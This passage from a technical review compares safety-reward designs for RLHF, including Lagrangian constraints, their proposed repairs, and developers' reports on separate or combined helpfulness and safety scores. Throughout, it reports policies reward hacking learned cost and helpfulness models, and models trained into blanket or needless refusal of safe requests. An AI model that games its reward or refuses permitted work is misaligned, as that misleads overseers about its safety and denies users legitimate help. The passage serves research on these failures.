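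The other tests used language models. A three-billion-parameter model planned routes for a simulated car, with limits on collisions, leaving the road and driving the wrong way. Other models solved grade-school math problems, where the goal was short answers and the constraints were correctness and proper formatting. The table also includes PPO with an adaptive multiplier, the approach closest to Safe RLHF.

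| Test | Combine first | Normalize first | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Math correct, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Math correct, 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| Math correct, 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Normalizing first did better than combining first in every row. When the car's planner combined first, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum without bringing violations down to the target. Normalizing first also missed the 99% target but came closer, reaching 92.8% in the real scenes, compared with 88.7% for combining first.

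These experiments show that λ can fail to enforce a constraint even when the measurements are sound. They don't test whether a policy can exploit a learned harm model, because each constraint used a fixed rule, such as whether the car had left the road.

Normalizing first could also cause trouble with a learned cost model. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, because it rescales every group of costs to the same spread. If a prompt's responses all have costs between −5.1 and −4.9, those differences count as much as the gap between a safe response and a dangerous one for another prompt. In a learned model, differences that small may be mostly error, so normalizing them would push the policy harder toward wording that only looks safer.

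### What the proposed repairs guarantee

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the constraint more reliable.

| Method | Weight on cost | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Constant, but applies only when average cost is over the limit | With a large enough weight, average learned cost is at most slightly over the limit |
| RePO, from Peng and colleagues | Never falls, and applies only to responses with costs above zero | The ideal solution has no response with a learned cost above zero |
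| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* | Rises and falls, with a stricter limit during training | Average learned cost is very likely within the limit |
| Optimistic updates, from Li and colleagues | Rises and falls, using the latest trend | The final policy approaches the best solution for the learned scores |

All four promises concern learned cost. In the missed-harm example, every response has a learned cost of −1 or less, so with a limit of 0, a policy that gives the harmful answer 67% of the time would satisfy all four.

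#### A constant penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* states that average cost will exceed the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have. If rewards run from 0 to 10, breaking the limit can gain the policy at most 10 points, so with a weight of 100, the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 is larger than any possible gain. If rewards can also be as low as −10, the possible gain is 20 points and the weight must be 200 to keep the excess within 0.1, although the theorem as printed still requires only 100.

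In practice, the paper uses a moderate weight chosen by experiment. Its cost scores run from 0 to 1, so with rewards from 0 to 10 and a weight of 10, the theorem's bound would allow a breach as large as the whole cost scale. The bound would then be useless, even if the method works well. A constant weight removes the delay in adjusting λ, but if the weight is large enough, its best policy is the same one an adaptive multiplier would eventually reach, including when the cost model is wrong.

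#### A penalty that never falls

RePO's λ never falls, so missed harm can't reduce it. This gives little protection, since the missed response has no penalty to multiply. False alarms become more serious. In the example, the false alarm would keep raising λ until refusals approached 100% or λ reached any maximum the developers had set. Under Safe RLHF, λ would stop at 0.54. After a temporary error, RePO's λ would also stay high even once the policy stopped giving the responses that had raised it.

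#### A test before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a safety test on prompts held back from training. The method computes an upper bound on average cost and releases the policy only if that bound is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Suppose the limit is 0, and 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 8. The 90% upper bound is about −0.18, so the policy passes. With an average of −0.2, the bound would be about +0.12 and the policy would fail.

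To make passing more likely, training adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost before comparing it with the limit. This partly discourages the policy from offsetting harmful responses with very safe ones. In the earlier example with costs of −10 and +5, the standard deviation is 7.5. Adding half of that to the average gives +1.25, which exceeds a limit of 0.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never released a policy that broke the limit. If its true failure rate had been 10%, the most its settings allowed, the chance of 30 straight successes would have been 4%. In another experiment, on a larger model with five limits from 0 down to −12, the method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though each result comes from a single run.

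The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. According to the paper, this may fail if people rephrase requests to avoid detection. A more basic problem is that the paper's cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, so an average cost below zero doesn't clearly correspond to what annotators would call safe.

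#### Anticipating the next change

Li and colleagues' optimistic method updates λ using twice the latest excess cost minus the previous one. If average cost falls from five points over the limit to three, the update uses an excess of only one point, so λ rises more slowly even before cost reaches the limit. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the final policy converges to the solution, or near it when the policy is a neural network with imperfect updates.

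They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. The policy trained with optimistic updates met the safety limit and scored better on both models than the one trained with ordinary updates. But they deliberately chose settings that would make ordinary updates unstable. Their step size for λ was 50 times the one Dai and colleagues used in round one, and their policy learning rate was about five times as high. The result shows that optimistic updates work better under harsh settings, but it doesn't show that Safe RLHF needed them.

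Anticipating changes in cost could backfire when the policy is learning to exploit the cost model's errors. If misleading wording moves the average cost score from one point over the limit to one point under, an ordinary update uses −1, while an optimistic update uses −3 and relaxes the penalty three times as fast.

#### Testing actual harm

Developers could adapt the release test to measure actual harm, because its statistics work for any score. They could have people label the held-back responses as safe or harmful and use those labels in place of the cost model's scores. If people judged 20 of 1,000 responses harmful, the 90% upper bound on the harmful share would be about 2.6%. That bound would still depend on the prompts and the annotators' judgment, but a policy couldn't pass just by exploiting the cost model.

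## What have developers of large models found when they score helpfulness and safety separately?

Developers of larger models have published several ways to combine helpfulness and safety judgments. None of the six reports below describes a weight that adapts during training, as λ does, so they help isolate the effect of scoring the two qualities separately. Most compare finished models, so they provide more evidence about the balance between helpfulness and safety than about exploitation.

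### One judge for both kinds of mistake

The newest report, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes how the AI developer Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. During the safety part of reinforcement learning, a single judge passes a response to a harmless request if it answers, and a response to a harmful request if it refuses or steers to something safer. The judge fails anything else. For a jailbreak, it also receives the intent behind the disguised request.

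This score penalizes needless refusals as well as harm, but training still made the model more cautious overall. In relative terms, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The mix of prompts may have contributed. Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one, so a policy that refused everything would have passed five sixths of the tasks. Reflection later trained the final model to imitate both this model and another specialized in coding and reasoning. Compliance with harmless requests then rose by 9.9%, while refusals of harmful ones fell by 4.4%.

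Reflection also compared two sizes of the safety-trained model, using the same data and recipe. Going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while performance on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Some over-refusal therefore seems to come from a model's limited ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, regardless of the reward. The judge in these tests worked much like the one used in training, so both could make the same mistakes.

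The clearest exploitation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* involved a different score. To teach the model to admit ignorance, Reflection first used a judge that scored hedged wrong answers higher than confident wrong ones. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this.

Reflection found that it could partly predict such problems before training. Let π be the share of responses that show some behavior, L the log-odds of that share, and g the behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations. Then

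dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant fitted on one earlier run. A behavior with a positive g spreads, and it spreads about 25 times faster when half the responses show it than when 1% do. Using only measurements from the first step, the formula predicted whether particular misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different rewards. Developers could use it to check whether R − λC favors a suspicious phrase, but they would need to know which phrase to look for.

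### A safety score with nothing to balance it

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows what can happen when safety is the whole reward. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on harmful and jailbreak prompts. One version earned a point whenever a safety classifier, the *guard*, rated both its reasoning and its answer safe. The other version also used a helpfulness score H from a separate reward model:

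- If the guard rated the reasoning or answer unsafe, the reward was H or −10, whichever was lower.
- If the response was a refusal, the reward was H or −5, whichever was lower.
- Otherwise, the reward was H.

The team used a much larger Qwen model and WildGuard as judges, to avoid relying on the guard to evaluate itself. These results are for the mode without written reasoning.

| Training | Safe, larger Qwen model | Safe, WildGuard | Refused, WildGuard |
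|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard, helpfulness and refusal | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model must have refused at least 134 (about 64%) of the harmless ones.

This is the closest any of these reports comes to a policy gaming a safety score by refusing. But the guard correctly rated refusals as safe, and both outside judges agreed. The policy exploited what the reward left out, not errors in the guard, so the score was still a sound measure of safety but a very poor measure of overall quality.

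The second reward fixed the problem, but it introduced a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered more. It also lets the model exploit the guard's errors. A harmful answer keeps its full helpfulness score if the guard misses it. If the guard wrongly flags a good answer, that answer gets −10 at most, so a refusal, which can get −5, may score higher.

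The two outside judges disagreed, which suggests that WildGuard may have missed some harm. After training with the second reward, the larger Qwen model rated 13.5% of responses unsafe, while WildGuard rated only 1.9% unsafe. If they judged the same responses, WildGuard rated safe at least 86% of those that the Qwen model rated unsafe. Before training, that minimum was 33%. WildGuard didn't supply the reward, but it is the same kind of classifier as the guard, so the harms that remain after training may be mainly those that such classifiers miss. The larger Qwen model may also just apply a stricter standard to borderline answers. Human ratings of the same responses would help decide between these explanations.

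### Multiplying instead of subtracting

OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to comply with a request or refuse it, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI says that its newer method, *safe-completion* training, instead centers on whether the output is safe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

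reward = h × s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can score on helpfulness by doing the task or, when the task isn't allowed, by offering useful alternatives.

The invented scores below compare this reward with subtracting a penalty for unsafe content, at two fixed weights.

| Response to a dangerous request | h | s | h × s | h − 0.5(1 − s) | h − 2(1 − s) |
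|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borderline answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Full harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |

When the scores are multiplied, a safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness. Subtraction with a weight of 0.5 ranks the borderline answer first and ties the harmful answer with the useful refusal. A weight of 2 prevents this, so subtraction can also stop helpfulness from making up for harm when both scores have a fixed range, but the scores in Safe RLHF do not.

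Multiplication also changes how errors reach the policy. If the two scores have errors e_h and e_s, the reward becomes

(h + e_h)(s + e_s) = hs + s · e_h + h · e_s + e_h · e_s

Because the two scores are multiplied, an error in the helpfulness score can't raise a response's reward when the safety grader correctly gives it zero. Under subtraction, the whole error would carry over into the reward. But multiplication also scales errors in the safety score by helpfulness, so missed harm inflates the reward most when the harmful answer is most useful. If the grader gave the full harmful answer in the table a safety score of 0.9, that answer's reward would rise from 0 to 0.9, well above every alternative.

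The cap on s blocks another way to exploit the reward. Once a response has a safety score of 1, extra disclaimers can't raise that score. They also can't offset a harmful response elsewhere, because this reward has no limit on average cost.

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training on two models that had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data. They also compared o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with GPT-5, although those two differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior.

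| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, reviewers also rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe. Results from OpenAI's automatic graders were mostly consistent with the reviewers' ratings, but showed a small loss of safety on malicious requests for illicit help.

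These results support rewarding safe forms of help, but they don't show that multiplying the two scores works better than subtracting a cost. The two models in the controlled comparison differed in their demonstration data as well as their reward, and neither was trained with a subtracted cost. The human ratings make it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting flaws in the graders, but people rated only the finished models.

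### Adding rules to a helpfulness model

An earlier OpenAI experiment came closer to comparing a blended score with separate ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons mixed with human rankings of responses to safety-related prompts. Their alternative kept a helpfulness-only reward model and added a score based on rules:

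total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the φ terms are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as "the response refuses" or "the response uses judgmental language." Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the weights so that better responses in a set of ranked examples would outscore worse ones by at least one point. They kept the weights fixed during reinforcement learning.

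The first policy trained on the mixed data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal as a bad example, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. According to Mu and colleagues, this made the reward model easier to hack.

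This is direct evidence that blending can create an exploitable error. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet it distorted how the model scored refusals of all the safe prompts. If the safety data had been used to train a separate model, the same gap in the data would not have affected the helpfulness model. But the researchers repaired the mixed model without splitting it, by adding a refusal as a bad example for every safe prompt.

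They then compared the repaired version with the rules. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | No unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Mixed human data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance, but the two methods also used different safety labels and different demonstrations. A further test on a smaller policy came closer to isolating the effect of the reward model. The researchers added the same rules to the mixed-data reward model, which raised the F1 score (a combination of the two percentages that is low if either one is low) from 85.7% to 93.9%. The rules with a helpfulness-only model scored 94.1%, so blending the underlying reward model made little difference once the rules were in place. This test is weaker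 evidence than the human ratings because it used the same rule graders as training.

Using the rules alone on safety-related prompts increased over-refusal only slightly, whereas Qwen's guard-only reward led to near-total refusal. Neither setup had a learned helpfulness score on those prompts, but the rules penalized refusing a safe request and the guard didn't. The reward has to penalize needless refusals to prevent blanket refusal, but that doesn't require a second learned model.

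### Using one score at a time

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for *Llama 2* because it thought a single model would struggle to both choose the better response and tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. Accuracy figures from Meta's own test sets modestly support this.

| Reward model | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
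| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The safety model was clearly worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness, but the helpfulness model, which had seen some safety data in training, was less than two points behind at judging safety. The table doesn't include a single model trained for both purposes, so it doesn't show that using separate models was better.

Meta trained the policy on one of the two scores for each response rather than adding them together. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. A harmful response to an untagged prompt would face no safety penalty if it scored above the threshold.

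The switch also makes the reward jump at the threshold. Suppose a response has a helpfulness score of 0.9. The policy is trained on a score of 0.14 if the safety score is 0.14, but on 0.9 if the safety score is 0.16. A small change in wording that moves the safety score past the threshold could therefore greatly increase the reward. *Llama 2* describes the KL penalty and regular collection of new preference data as defenses against inaccurate rewards, but it doesn't test whether policies exploited this jump.

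The Chinese developer DeepSeek separated the scores even more completely in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each general training prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the response. The policy still hacked the helpfulness model. The policy's reward kept rising while its performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

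Among the six reports, only this result shows a learned preference score and an outside measure diverging during training, and it happened despite separate reward models. DeepSeek blames biases in the reward model, but training on general prompts could have weakened the model's coding for other reasons, and contest problems test helpfulness only indirectly. DeepSeek doesn't compare the result with a blended model, and it documents hacking only for the helpfulness score.

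A weak KL penalty may have made the hacking easier. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and kept most of its settings for the second, while Dai and colleagues used 0.1. The reward scales may differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. To limit the hacking, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.
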